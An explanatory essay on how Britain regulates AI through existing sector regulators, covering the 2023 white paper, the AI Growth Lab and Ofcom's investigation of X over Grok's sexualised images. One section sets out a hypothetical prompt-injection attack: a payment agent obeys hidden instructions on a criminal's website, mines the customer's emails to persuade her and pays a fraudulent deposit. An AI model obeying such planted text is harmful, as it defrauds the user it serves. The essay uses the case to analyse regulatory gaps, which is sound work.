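# Light-touch or hands-off: how Britain regulates AI, and whether governments should regulate frontier AI at all

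## What light-touch and hands-off mean, and who regulates AI in Britain

The United Kingdom regulates artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through laws and regulators that are older than the technology. The financial regulator oversees a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications, and the medicines regulator a company that sells AI software for reading X-rays. Parliament has passed no law specifically for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these models, but only with the developers' agreement.

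Politicians disagree about whether this is enough. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, asked for new legal duties on frontier developers (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that passing a British law would not make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He also rejected compulsory outside testing before release (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). In September, however, a government spokesperson had conceded that the existing rules might not stay sufficient as AI improves (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

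### Two labels, often for one policy

Under a hands-off policy, the state places no special duties on AI developers, and nobody in government actively oversees them. General law still applies, so a customer can sue a developer for breach of contract, and prosecutors can charge it with fraud. Under light-touch regulation, existing regulators apply existing law to AI, mostly through guidance and voluntary arrangements, and the state adds few new duties.

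Many writers use "light-touch" and "hands-off" interchangeably. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, calls the government's 2022 strategy light-touch and then describes its approach from 2022 to 2024 as hands-off. Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap* uses both labels for the same policy within one paragraph.

The same policy can be light-touch for one company and nearly hands-off for another, which makes the two terms easy to confuse. In July 2022 ministers asked regulators to focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones, and to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens. A bank therefore has a regulator, but a restrained one. *AI regulation in the UK*, a February 2026 survey by the law firm Bird & Bird, quotes Nikhil Rathi, who runs the Financial Conduct Authority, telling firms that it will "not come after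 you every time something goes wrong" with AI. He said the authority would reserve its attention for egregious failures that firms do not deal with.

A company that trains a frontier model has no such overseer, because no regulator is responsible for the safety of the model itself. Without a regulator, there can be no light-touch regulation. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired a Lords committee on AI, raised this objection in 2023, predicting "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator". AISI has since filled part of the gap, which makes "light-touch" a fairer description of British policy as a whole than "hands-off", though developers can still legally refuse to be tested.

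### From general law to a power to stop a model

Governments have more than these two options. The list below runs from the least compulsion of AI developers to the most.

1. General law only. In a parliamentary answer of January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, named data protection, competition, equality and copyright law among the rules that already cover AI. An employer that screens out women with a biased model breaks equality law whether or not any official has thought about AI.
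2. Guidance from existing regulators. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has published an explanation of which AI chatbots the Online Safety Act 2023 covers and which aspects of them it does not.
3. Voluntary testing. A developer lets AISI examine a model before customers can use it, and may refuse.
4. Duties to disclose and report. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 obliged American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
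5. Compulsory testing. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers to evaluate models that carry "systemic risk", a class that lawmakers first defined as models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer may run those evaluations itself. Reynolds was rejecting a stricter rule, under which an outsider must test the model before release.
6. Licensing, or a power to stop a model. The campaign group ControlAI proposes a British regulator that would license data centres able to perform more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, license developers who build applications on an approved model, and enforce bans on specific dangerous capabilities.

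Britain relies on voluntary testing for frontier developers but regulates some AI products much more strictly. According to Bird & Bird, software that uses AI for a medical purpose will very probably count as a medical device. If it does, its maker must meet the medical device regulations before putting it on the market. The general-purpose model underneath such a product needs no approval.

Guidance can work well when the regulator also has legal powers to use if needed. The data protection regulator audited makers of AI recruitment tools, with their consent, and found that some filtered candidates by protected characteristics and some had scraped millions of profiles from job sites. It made about 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them, knowing that the same regulator could investigate and fine them. AISI has no such power, so its access depends on the developer's goodwill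 and on what the developer gains from the tests.

### Why frontier AI fits ordinary regulation badly

Most regulators oversee one field, but a frontier model can write software, advise a patient and draft a loan agreement, so it spans several fields and is no regulator's main responsibility. Louise McCormack, an AI consultant interviewed by Computer Weekly, pointed out that faults such as opacity and bias appear wherever people use the model, so each sector regulator has to deal with the same problem separately. Some dangers fall outside every sector. If a model gave useful help to someone designing a pathogen, neither the financial regulator nor the communications regulator would have had an obvious reason to examine it beforehand.

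A second difficulty is that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted. British law can still apply to them, as data protection and online safety law already do to foreign companies that serve people in Britain. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, argues Parliament can likewise set the terms for AI sold in the country. But Ritchie and colleagues, who favour a frontier regulator, accept that Britain is a small enough market for a company to leave if the rules require more than it already does elsewhere. Open-weight models are harder still to control, because anyone can download their trained parameters. After release there may be no seller in Britain to regulate, and no way to recall the copies.

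British technology law changes more slowly than frontier AI. AISI measured the longest cyber tasks that frontier models could finish reliably. Their length had been doubling every five months since late 2024, or growing about fivefold a year, and the most recent models were well above that trend, according to *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament in September 2026 (Narayan, 2026). By comparison, ministers proposed a regulator for online harms in April 2019, and the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. Over a period that long, the length of those tasks would double ten times if the trend lasted.

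Opponents of a frontier AI law expect it to be out of date by the time it takes effect. Supporters answer that an Act can state broad aims and leave the detail to secondary legislation, which ministers make with less scrutiny than a bill receives. That would be quicker, but it would also give ministers a lot of discretion over an industry whose investment they are seeking.

### Regulating a use, or regulating the developer

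British governments of both parties have preferred to regulate what people do with AI. The 2022 policy paper set out the principle that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Narayan (2026) gave the current version in another parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, in February 2026, saying that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of ..." because AI has so many applications.

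A good argument for this is that harm usually depends on context, and the user knows the context. A model that drafts restaurant menus needs little supervision. If an employer uses the same model to rank job applicants, the ranking can break discrimination law, and the employer chose the task, supplied the data and can check the results. Rules aimed at the model would also burden the company that supplies it to the restaurant, even though the risk comes from the employer's use.

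The argument weakens when the danger comes from what a model can do for anybody. Ritchie and colleagues argue for regulating developers mainly because developers know more about a model and have more control over it. A developer can measure a model's capabilities, change its training data and teach it to refuse harmful requests. A hospital or law firm that rents the model can do little of this. Ritchie and colleagues add, more speculatively, that if much of the economy comes to depend on a handful of models, one fault could spread everywhere at once, which is a reason governments already give for supervising large banks directly. Some risks also arise before there are any customers, while a company is using a new model internally.

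They also reject the idea that a country must choose between the two kinds of rule. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and doctors must still prescribe it properly. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots have separate duties. The comparison shows that the two kinds of rule can coexist, but it is weaker evidence that developer rules would work for AI today. Aviation regulators have settled standards to test an aircraft against, whereas the first of the ten gaps that the business committee found in British policy is that it does not define acceptable harm from frontier AI.

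Calls to extend duties to developers have also come from outside the safety debate. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, recommended due diligence duties for both AI developers and the organisations that deploy AI (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*).

### Four regulators and their forum

Four bodies do most of the cross-economy work. The Information Commission still goes by ICO, the initials of its predecessor, the Information Commissioner's Office.

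| Regulator | What it oversees | What it can order | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commission (ICO) | Use of personal data | Hand over information; change or stop the use of data; fines up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Personal data used to train or run AI; decisions made by software alone |
| Ofcom | Telecoms, broadcasting, post and online safety | Fix breaches of online safety duties; fines up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher; it can ask a court to block a service | AI on social media and search services; some chatbots; AI pornography sites |
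| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Conduct of financial firms and markets | Stop an activity; compensate customers; fines with no fixed ceiling; it can withdraw a firm's permission to trade | Use of AI by banks, insurers and advisers, including AI bought from others |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition, mergers and consumer protection | Abandon or undo a merger; change unfair practices; fines up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Deals between large technology firms and AI developers; misleading AI products |

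These powers are strong, but none of them is based on the safety of a model. The CMA is the clearest example. Since December 2023 it has opened merger investigations into five partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. Bird & Bird report that the CMA found it had no jurisdiction over four of them and cleared the fifth, Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI. Even in a full investigation, the CMA would have examined whether the deal harmed competition, and would have cleared a deal involving a dangerous model if the market remained competitive.

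The ICO comes closest to regulating development, because training a model usually involves personal data. It has been seeking assurances from developers about how they protect that data. Its role in regulating use is also changing under new rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which had come into force by late February 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke. Ofcom has fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site, which makes fake nude images of real people, for failing to check users' ages. The FCA had taken no enforcement action over AI by February 2026 and had focused on schemes where firms try out AI products under its supervision. In March 2026 the CMA advised businesses that use AI agents on steps they should take to protect consumers, which are listed in *Part 1*, a guide from the law firm RPC.

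An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running software or using websites, to reach a goal. An agent that shops for its owner could concern all four regulators, because it handles personal data, makes payments, chooses between sellers and reads online content. The regulators coordinate on such overlaps through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which dates from 2020. The forum has no powers of its own, and although coordination can settle which regulator deals with a problem, it cannot create a power that none of the four has. The forum's members share research, try to avoid contradicting one another, and publish common positions. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), for example, explains how existing law applies to personal agents. Two weeks later, in a joint letter to ministers, the DRCF (2026) set out what its members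 expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

### How a proposal becomes law

Only Parliament can create such a power, and four terms from its procedure recur in the history of British AI policy. A white paper sets out a policy the government intends to follow, often before it drafts a law. The King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads at the opening of a session of Parliament, lists the bills ministers plan to introduce. They are not obliged to introduce them. A select committee report gives the findings of a group of MPs or peers, usually from several parties, who can summon evidence and witnesses but cannot make law. The government has two months to reply. A bill normally becomes an Act once the Commons and the Lords have each debated it, examined it in detail and agreed on the same text, and the monarch has given formal assent.

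## The 2023 white paper: five principles and no new regulator

MPs and peers advised against a general AI law years before ministers adopted that position. In October 2016 the Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded that it was too soon for rules covering the whole field, and asked for a standing commission to study the ethical and legal questions. In April 2018 a Lords committee chaired by Lord Clement-Jones called blanket AI regulation inappropriate at that stage. It thought existing sector regulators were best placed to judge what their fields needed, and proposed a cross-sector code with five principles. Clement-Jones had therefore recommended much of the white paper's design before he warned in 2023 about AI development with no regulator.

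Ministers took up the idea gradually. Their Plan for Digital Regulation and National AI Strategy, both from 2021, promised proportionate rules that would support innovation. The July 2022 policy paper added draft principles for regulators to apply, with a small amount of central coordination. More than 130 organisations and individuals responded, and the feedback was that regulators would need much more coordination.

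The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the full scheme in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Existing regulators would apply five principles to AI in their own fields. The government would not create an AI regulator or, at first, pass an AI law.

Companies had asked for part of this approach. They told DSIT that uncoordinated demands from different regulators cost them money, and that without rules common to all sectors they were unsure what the law required. DSIT gave the example of a fictional insurer that delays an AI pricing tool. Data protection, equality, consumer and financial rules might all apply, and the insurer cannot work out how they fit together.

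The consultation drew 409 written responses, according to *UK staying the course on pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a note by the law firm Freshfields. Ministers replied on 6 February 2024 in DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. They kept the principles and still put nothing into statute. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the approach. Their support is weak evidence in its favour, because a stricter law would have bound them. The department also accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures for AI. It promised to legislate when it was confident that this was right, but set no date.

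### What the principles ask for

DSIT built the principles on an earlier set from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body.

- **Safety, security and robustness.** An AI system should work reliably and resist attack, and the people responsible should keep checking it for risks throughout its life.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should know when and why an organisation is using AI. They should also be able to find out how it reaches decisions, in as much detail as the risk justifies.
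- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** Identifiable organisations should answer for a system at each stage, from research to use.
- **Contestability and redress.** Someone whom an AI decision harms should be able to challenge it.

The principles can conflict. For instance, a bank may need data on its customers' ethnicity to check whether a lending model treats ethnic groups fairly, but privacy rules discourage it from collecting that data. DSIT left such trade-offs to each regulator.

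The government kept the principles out of statute because it thought new legal requirements on businesses would be rigid and would slow its response to later advances. It did expect to give regulators a statutory duty to "have due regard" to the principles. Regulators would have to show that they had considered each principle, but could still decide that their sector needed no action. Some regulators had told DSIT that they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles, which the duty would have provided. DSIT reserved the right to drop the plan if monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked. In February 2024 it reported that many respondents saw benefits in the duty, and decided to keep the matter under review.

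### How a principle reaches a company

Another of DSIT's fictional companies sells software that shortlists job applicants. The scheme would reach it in four steps.

1. A regulator works out which principles matter for the AI uses it oversees. For recruitment software, fairness is an obvious one.
2. It connects the principle to law that it already enforces. Fairness in recruitment corresponds to the Equality Act 2010 and to the rule in data protection law that organisations must process personal data fairly.
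3. It issues guidance on what compliance looks like. DSIT imagined the equality, data protection and employment agency regulators writing this jointly, with advice on testing for bias and on what to tell applicants. They could also point the company to published technical standards.
4. It monitors the market, and investigates if something goes wrong. If the software rejects women unfairly, the regulator acts under equality or data protection law.

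Regulators cannot fine a company for breaching the fairness principle itself. They can enforce a principle only through existing law, and where no law matches it, they can only encourage companies to follow it. This limit is clearest for contestability. DSIT stated that the principles would create no new rights or routes to redress, so a person with no existing claim against an AI decision would still have none.

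Central government would do the work that separate regulators could not. DSIT promised to check whether the scheme was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look ahead for new ones, and help regulators interpret the principles consistently. It would also advise businesses, educate the public, support trials of new products and keep British practice compatible with rules abroad. DSIT said its risk work would include unlikely but high-impact dangers, such as existential risk from artificial general intelligence and the use of AI to make biological weapons. If a serious risk fell outside every regulator's remit, DSIT would propose a remedy, such as widening one regulator's remit.

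By February 2024 DSIT had recruited a risk team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law. It planned to set up a steering committee of officials and regulators by that spring, consult on the risk register and on how to evaluate the scheme, and review gaps in regulators' powers. It had also written to regulators asking for their AI plans by 30 April, which let the public compare them.

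### The arguments for this design, and their weak points

DSIT took its argument about timing from Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, who had warned in a review that rushed rules could stifle innovation. There was also a good technical reason to wait. DSIT noted that researchers did not agree on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do. (These are large models that companies can adapt to many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots.) A law drafted in early 2023 would have had to define which models were dangerous and set out what developers must do about them, with little evidence for either.

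Waiting for evidence only helps if somebody can collect it, and in 2023 the developers held most of it and had no duty to share it. In its case study on language models, DSIT suggested a partial answer, that the law might require companies to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Nobody needs to understand how a model works to apply that rule, and ministers would have learned from the reports who was building the most powerful systems. DSIT asked consultees about measuring computing power but proposed no such law. The argument for waiting was therefore sound against detailed safety rules in 2023, but much weaker against a duty to report.

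DSIT's second argument was the familiar one that harm depends on how AI is used. As regulators had urged, it also considered what would be lost by not using AI. Two radiologists check every mammogram, which delays diagnosis, and a company was working with the NHS to test AI for the second check. Rules that kept such a tool out of hospitals would make patients wait longer, and nobody would record the delay as an AI harm.

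The argument from use could support the policy for hospitals and banks, but hardly for developers of frontier general-purpose models, and DSIT itself supplied the evidence. In 2023 it conceded that language models were unlikely to fall within any one regulator's remit. A year later ministers wrote that the most capable systems had "the least coverage by existing regulation" despite posing some of the greatest potential risk. The law firm DAC Beachcroft, which quotes the passage, explains that existing rules deal better with risks that arise when a product reaches users than with those that arise while a developer is building the model.

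The remaining argument against a new regulator was that existing regulators know their sectors. The medicines regulator had already published a roadmap for AI in medical devices in 2022, and a new AI regulator would have taken years to match its understanding of clinical evidence. DSIT also feared that a new body would conflict with the existing ones.

But a regulator that knows its sector well can still know little about AI. DSIT's own research found gaps at many regulators. Some lacked technical staff, some did not know how AI was changing the businesses they oversaw, and some had trouble working with other regulators on the same product. Sector law can also rest on assumptions that no longer hold once AI is involved. Britain keeps its roads safe partly by licensing human drivers, and DSIT acknowledged that more expertise at existing bodies could not fill the gap that opened when software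 began to drive. Although the government preferred to rely on existing regulators, it needed a new law for self-driving cars, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024.

### A payment agent defrauds a customer

Suppose a bank offers its customers an AI agent that finds and pays tradespeople. A software company built the agent on a frontier model from a third company. A customer lets the agent read her emails and past payments, and asks it to find a roofer. The agent visits a criminal's website, which contains hidden instructions for AI agents, and follows them. It uses details of her leaking roof and insurance claim from her emails to write a persuasive recommendation of the criminal's firm, and pays the firm a £3,000 deposit as soon as she agrees.

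Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. It works because a language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from those in the text it reads. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses this weakness. The four regulators meant the paper to prompt debate, not to state policy. It also considers a milder case, a retailer's shopping assistant, and the same reasoning applies to the roofer.

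| Regulator | Whom it could act against | Possible grounds | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | The bank | Failure to avoid foreseeable harm to a customer; poor risk controls | Whether the bank should have foreseen this attack |
| ICO | The bank, and perhaps the software company | Weak security; access to more personal data than the task needed | Which company was responsible for the data at each point |
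| CMA | The bank, as the business that supplied the agent to her | Misleading claims about the agent; unfair contract terms; a substandard service | Whether anyone misled her, or the agent simply failed |
| Ofcom | Whoever provides the agent | Failure to assess and reduce the risk of users meeting fraudulent content | Whether the agent counts as a search service |

The FCA has the clearest route. It has no special requirements for AI agents, but its Consumer Duty obliges financial firms to deliver good outcomes for customers, whether a person or a program makes the payment. The FCA could ask the bank how it tested the agent and monitored the results, and which senior manager was accountable. If the customer had bought the agent directly from the software company, the FCA would first have to establish whether the company was carrying on a business that needs its permission.

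The ICO would ask why an agent looking for a roofer could search all her emails, because data protection law limits an organisation to the personal data it needs for its purpose. If the agent makes decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, the law may also require meaningful human involvement, and tapping "approve" on a message the agent wrote to persuade her may not be enough. An agent that searches more than one website or database may also be a search engine under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, but the DRCF cautions that this depends on the facts of each case. If she had only asked the agent to pay a known supplier, Ofcom would probably have no role.

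The police can pursue the criminal, though they may not find him. The model's developer is a harder case. It may have made no promise to the customer, and it is neither her bank nor the seller of the agent. None of the four regulators has an obvious ground for acting against it merely because its model was easy to deceive. Yet it may be the company best able to make the model resist such instructions, which would protect other companies' customers as well as the bank's. When the DRCF asked for views in 2025, respondents wanted regulators to consider the responsibilities of companies that develop the underlying models and agents, including for fraud, and the DRCF reported this request but did not settle the question.

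DSIT had faced the same problem in 2023. It wrote that legal responsibility should rest with whoever can best identify and reduce a risk, but judged it too soon to change the law on liability. It feared that placing too much liability on businesses that use AI could deter them from adopting it, and that placing too much on developers could hamper innovation. Both fears are reasonable, but leaving the law alone keeps liability wherever older laws happen to put it, which in this example is mostly with the bank.

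Responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents deal with one another. If the roofer and the payment company also used agents, an error in one could pass through the others, and the customer might not know which business to complain to. The DRCF mentions Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable after its chatbot gave a passenger bad advice. The ruling suggests that a company cannot blame its own software, though it does not bind British courts and involved only one company and one chatbot. Detailed logs of each agent's actions would help, and the ICO expects organisations to keep them.

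Commentators drew different lessons from the paper. The law firm Ashurst, in *DRCF*, stressed the regulators' shared view that existing law applies to agents. The policy news service Digital Watch, in *The future of agentic AI*, found gaps that sector-based regulation "was not built to address". In the roofing case, Ashurst is right about the bank, which has several regulators, and Digital Watch is right about the developer, which may have none.

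### What regulators had done by 2026

Regulators have mostly produced guidance. The ICO updated its advice on fairness in AI in 2023, and by April 2026 was consulting on new guidance about automated decisions, according to Osborne Clarke. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI. The FCA explained in April 2024 how its existing rules apply to AI, and the CMA's advice on AI agents takes the same approach. Companies seem content with this method. *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations consulted by the DRCF wanted clearer guidance and no new Act for agents.

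In February 2024 DSIT announced £10 million to help regulators build their AI skills and tools, out of a package of more than £100 million that went mostly to nine new research hubs. Split equally among the 14 regulators DSIT had asked for AI plans, the £10 million would have given each about £700,000. That would have funded a small team for a few years, but it was little compared with the resources of the companies a regulator might have to investigate. DSIT had also suggested a shared pool of AI experts whom any regulator could call on, which would have suited the smaller regulators better than separate teams.

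Regulators have since gained some practical experience. The FCA works with firms as they start using AI systems, through a scheme called AI Live Testing, and has promised an evaluation by the end of March 2027. The four DRCF members are adopting generative AI in their own work, according to DRCF (2026), and regulators have experimented with agents that check whether companies comply with the rules.

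Enforcement has been sparse. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary notice against Snap because it thought the company had not properly assessed its chatbot's privacy risks, particularly to children. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a fine. It then used the case to advise other companies. Regulators have had few comparable cases apart from Ofcom's fine for the "nudification" site. Ofcom faced a harder test over sexualised images from the chatbot Grok.

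A short list of cases could mean that companies follow the guidance, or that regulators lack the staff to find out when they do not. The Snap case supports the first explanation, since the company changed its conduct without the ICO having to penalise it. But the ICO could enforce data protection law in that case, as it could with the recruitment tools, so the case gives little reason to expect the same result where a regulator has only a principle to apply.

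### The AI Growth Lab

The white paper also promised a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms try products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. DSIT preferred at first to offer firms tailored advice, which it thought it could deliver sooner. An earlier sandbox, run by the FCA, had worked with more than 800 businesses and, by DSIT's figures, brought their products to market about 40% faster. But firms choose to apply, so the 40% figure may partly reflect which firms took part.

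The AI Growth Lab, which the Labour government proposed in October 2025, was more ambitious. It would offer a supervised, time-limited space to "modify or disapply certain regulatory requirements", according to a consultation question quoted in *BCS' response to the AI Growth Lab consultation* (Penketh, 2026), from the professional body for computing. Ministers said regulation was slowing adoption in fields such as planning, clinical care and robotics. They also asked how to make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation, according to *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment*, from the technology trade association techUK. DSIT's call for evidence, *AI Growth Lab*, proposed that the Lab should operate across the United Kingdom on matters reserved to Westminster.

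A trial of this kind can produce better evidence than a consultation. If a hospital uses an AI tool under a relaxed rule and patients do no worse, the stricter rule may be unnecessary. But trials are short and closely watched, and rare harms may appear only after thousands of ordinary uses. Permanent changes made through secondary legislation could therefore be based on too little evidence.

A regulator cannot usually suspend an Act of Parliament for a trial, so the full Lab needs new law. On 26 March 2026 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, asked what legislation ministers planned (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the business department that the government intended to bring some forward, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*. On 5 June Narayan was still describing what the Lab "would" do, and said the evidence would inform further policy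 work.

Three days later the government announced a smaller version that needed no new law. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026) sets out a scheme in which the ICO and three legal regulators help firms test AI products within existing legal requirements. Taking part does not count as approval. The Solicitors Regulation Authority said in *AI Growth Lab* that applications would open later that summer to legal technology companies, legal service providers and conveyancing firms. It also expected the work to identify unintended barriers in regulators' own rules, some of which regulators can change without Parliament.

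## Grok's sexualised images: existing law put to the test

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which people can use as a separate service or through an account on Musk's social network X that replies to their posts. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, reports emerged in late 2025 that people were asking Grok to remove the clothes from photographs of women and children, and large numbers of the resulting images appeared on X. Most cases involving a frontier developer have no obvious regulator, but this one fell to Ofcom because X plainly came under the Online Safety Act.

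### From the first reports to an unfinished investigation

X at first treated the images as its users' responsibility. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a warning from X's safety account at the start of January 2026 that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 5 January Ofcom contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in Britain. X replied on time. It also introduced a new charging policy for Grok, which Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* described as an apparent attempt to deflect criticism.

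Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. PYMNTS reported that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, welcomed it and said it should finish quickly. Three days later X said it had taken steps to stop the Grok account creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the steps but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong. The following week it sent X legally binding demands for information.

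The European Commission also opened a case on 26 January, and the ICO began investigating X and xAI on 3 February. The ICO is asking whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards. Unlike Ofcom's investigation, the ICO's covers Grok's development as well as its use.

On 14 October Ofcom set aside the child protection part of its case without making findings, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had discovered that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes open pornography that X was supposed to keep behind age checks. The fault had no direct connection with the Grok reports, and X corrected it immediately. Ofcom is still examining whether X failed in its duties on illegal content. By 14 October, nine months into the investigation, it had not established whether X broke the law or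 issued a provisional notice, which must come before any fine.

### What the Act required of X

Ofcom does not tell platforms which posts to delete. It judges whether they have suitable systems for dealing with illegal material. Since March 2025 the Act has placed four main duties of this kind on services where users share content with one another:

1. Assess the risk that people in Britain will see illegal content, and update the assessment before making any significant change to the service.
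2. Take proportionate steps to stop people seeing "priority" illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material.
3. Take illegal content down quickly after becoming aware of it.
4. Give users an easy way to report it and to complain.

In January 2026 it was already an offence to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to possess a sexual image of a child, even if AI had made the image. But it was not yet an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult.

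Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that when a user posts an AI-made image, a platform has the same duties as for any other image. On X, however, Grok's own account was producing images in reply to users. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* argues that a platform's duties cover only user-generated content, which excludes material from an account the platform controls, whether a person or a chatbot runs it. But Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* points to a section that counts content a user generates with software as user-generated. X could rely on the first argument and Ofcom on the second. Ofcom evidently thinks it has a case, though a court may have to decide.

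If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order X to fix it and fine the company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue. In the most serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms or advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it. The court must be satisfied that the order is an appropriate and proportionate way to prevent significant harm to people in Britain. Ofcom has said it is unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely, because they could restrict freedom of expression.

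These orders are not much use in an emergency. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a Lords committee, Ofcom's online safety director, Griffiths (2026), explained that Ofcom can begin the process only while a service is still in breach. Even an interim order needs roughly as much evidence as a full one. If X's changes of 15 January brought it back within the law, Ofcom could no longer ask a court to restrict X over the earlier images, although it could still fine it. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself require temporary action in urgent cases.

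### The chatbots outside the Act

Parliament designed the Act for social media, search engines and pornography sites. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot at all if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. A chatbot that fails any of these tests may be only partly covered.

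| What the AI service does | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Makes an image that users can share with one another on the service | Yes, including the duties on illegal content |
| Shows a user illegal material that it found by searching the web | Yes, because this is search content |
| Makes a pornographic image for one user, with no searching or sharing | Partly: the provider must check users' ages |
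| Encourages one user to self-harm, with no searching or sharing | No |

Ofcom could therefore investigate X over the images, but could not investigate xAI over illegal images created by the standalone Grok service. It instead considered whether xAI was checking ages properly. Age checks may keep children from seeing fake nudes, but they don't protect the women depicted.

Parliament had already heard about the gap. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* records that in late 2025 peers were told of a test in which campaigners posed as a 13-year-old on ChatGPT and received a list of pills for an overdose within 40 minutes. One peer warned that the Act did not clearly cover such products. *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps* (Hersey, 2025) reports that on 10 December Narayan told MPs that existing regulation already covered AI sector by sector, and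 invited them to point out any gaps. By 2 March 2026 ministers accepted that the Act applied unevenly to generative AI, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026).

### What Parliament and ministers changed

Most of the changes are in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April.

| Change | Whom it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
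| Offence of creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | The person who makes or asks for the image | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Offence of making or supplying a "nudification" tool, with up to three years in prison | Developers and suppliers | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Offence of making, possessing or supplying a generator of child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison | Developers, suppliers and owners | Passed, but not yet in force in late July 2026 |
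| Power to extend the Online Safety Act to more AI services | Providers of chatbots and other generators | Power in force since 29 April 2026; no new duties yet |

Parliament had passed an offence of creating such sexualised images in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but ministers had not brought the offence into force when Grok's images spread. On 12 January Kendall announced that creating and requesting such images would also become priority offences, according to an earlier letter by Hanson and Levitt (2026). Platforms must do more to prevent priority offences than to deal with other illegal content.

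The nudification offence in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 clearly covers an app whose purpose is to undress people, but less clearly covers a general-purpose model like Grok. A prosecutor would have to show that a reasonable person would think the company had supplied the tool for making fake intimate images. The company would then have a defence if it proved that it had taken "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making them without consent. A developer that tests its image model and fixes the problems it finds will be better able to use that defence, so the offence encourages testing but does not require it.

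The offence concerning child abuse images is narrower and targets models optimised to make them, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet on the subject. Parliament also approved a duty on platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against the spread of such images.

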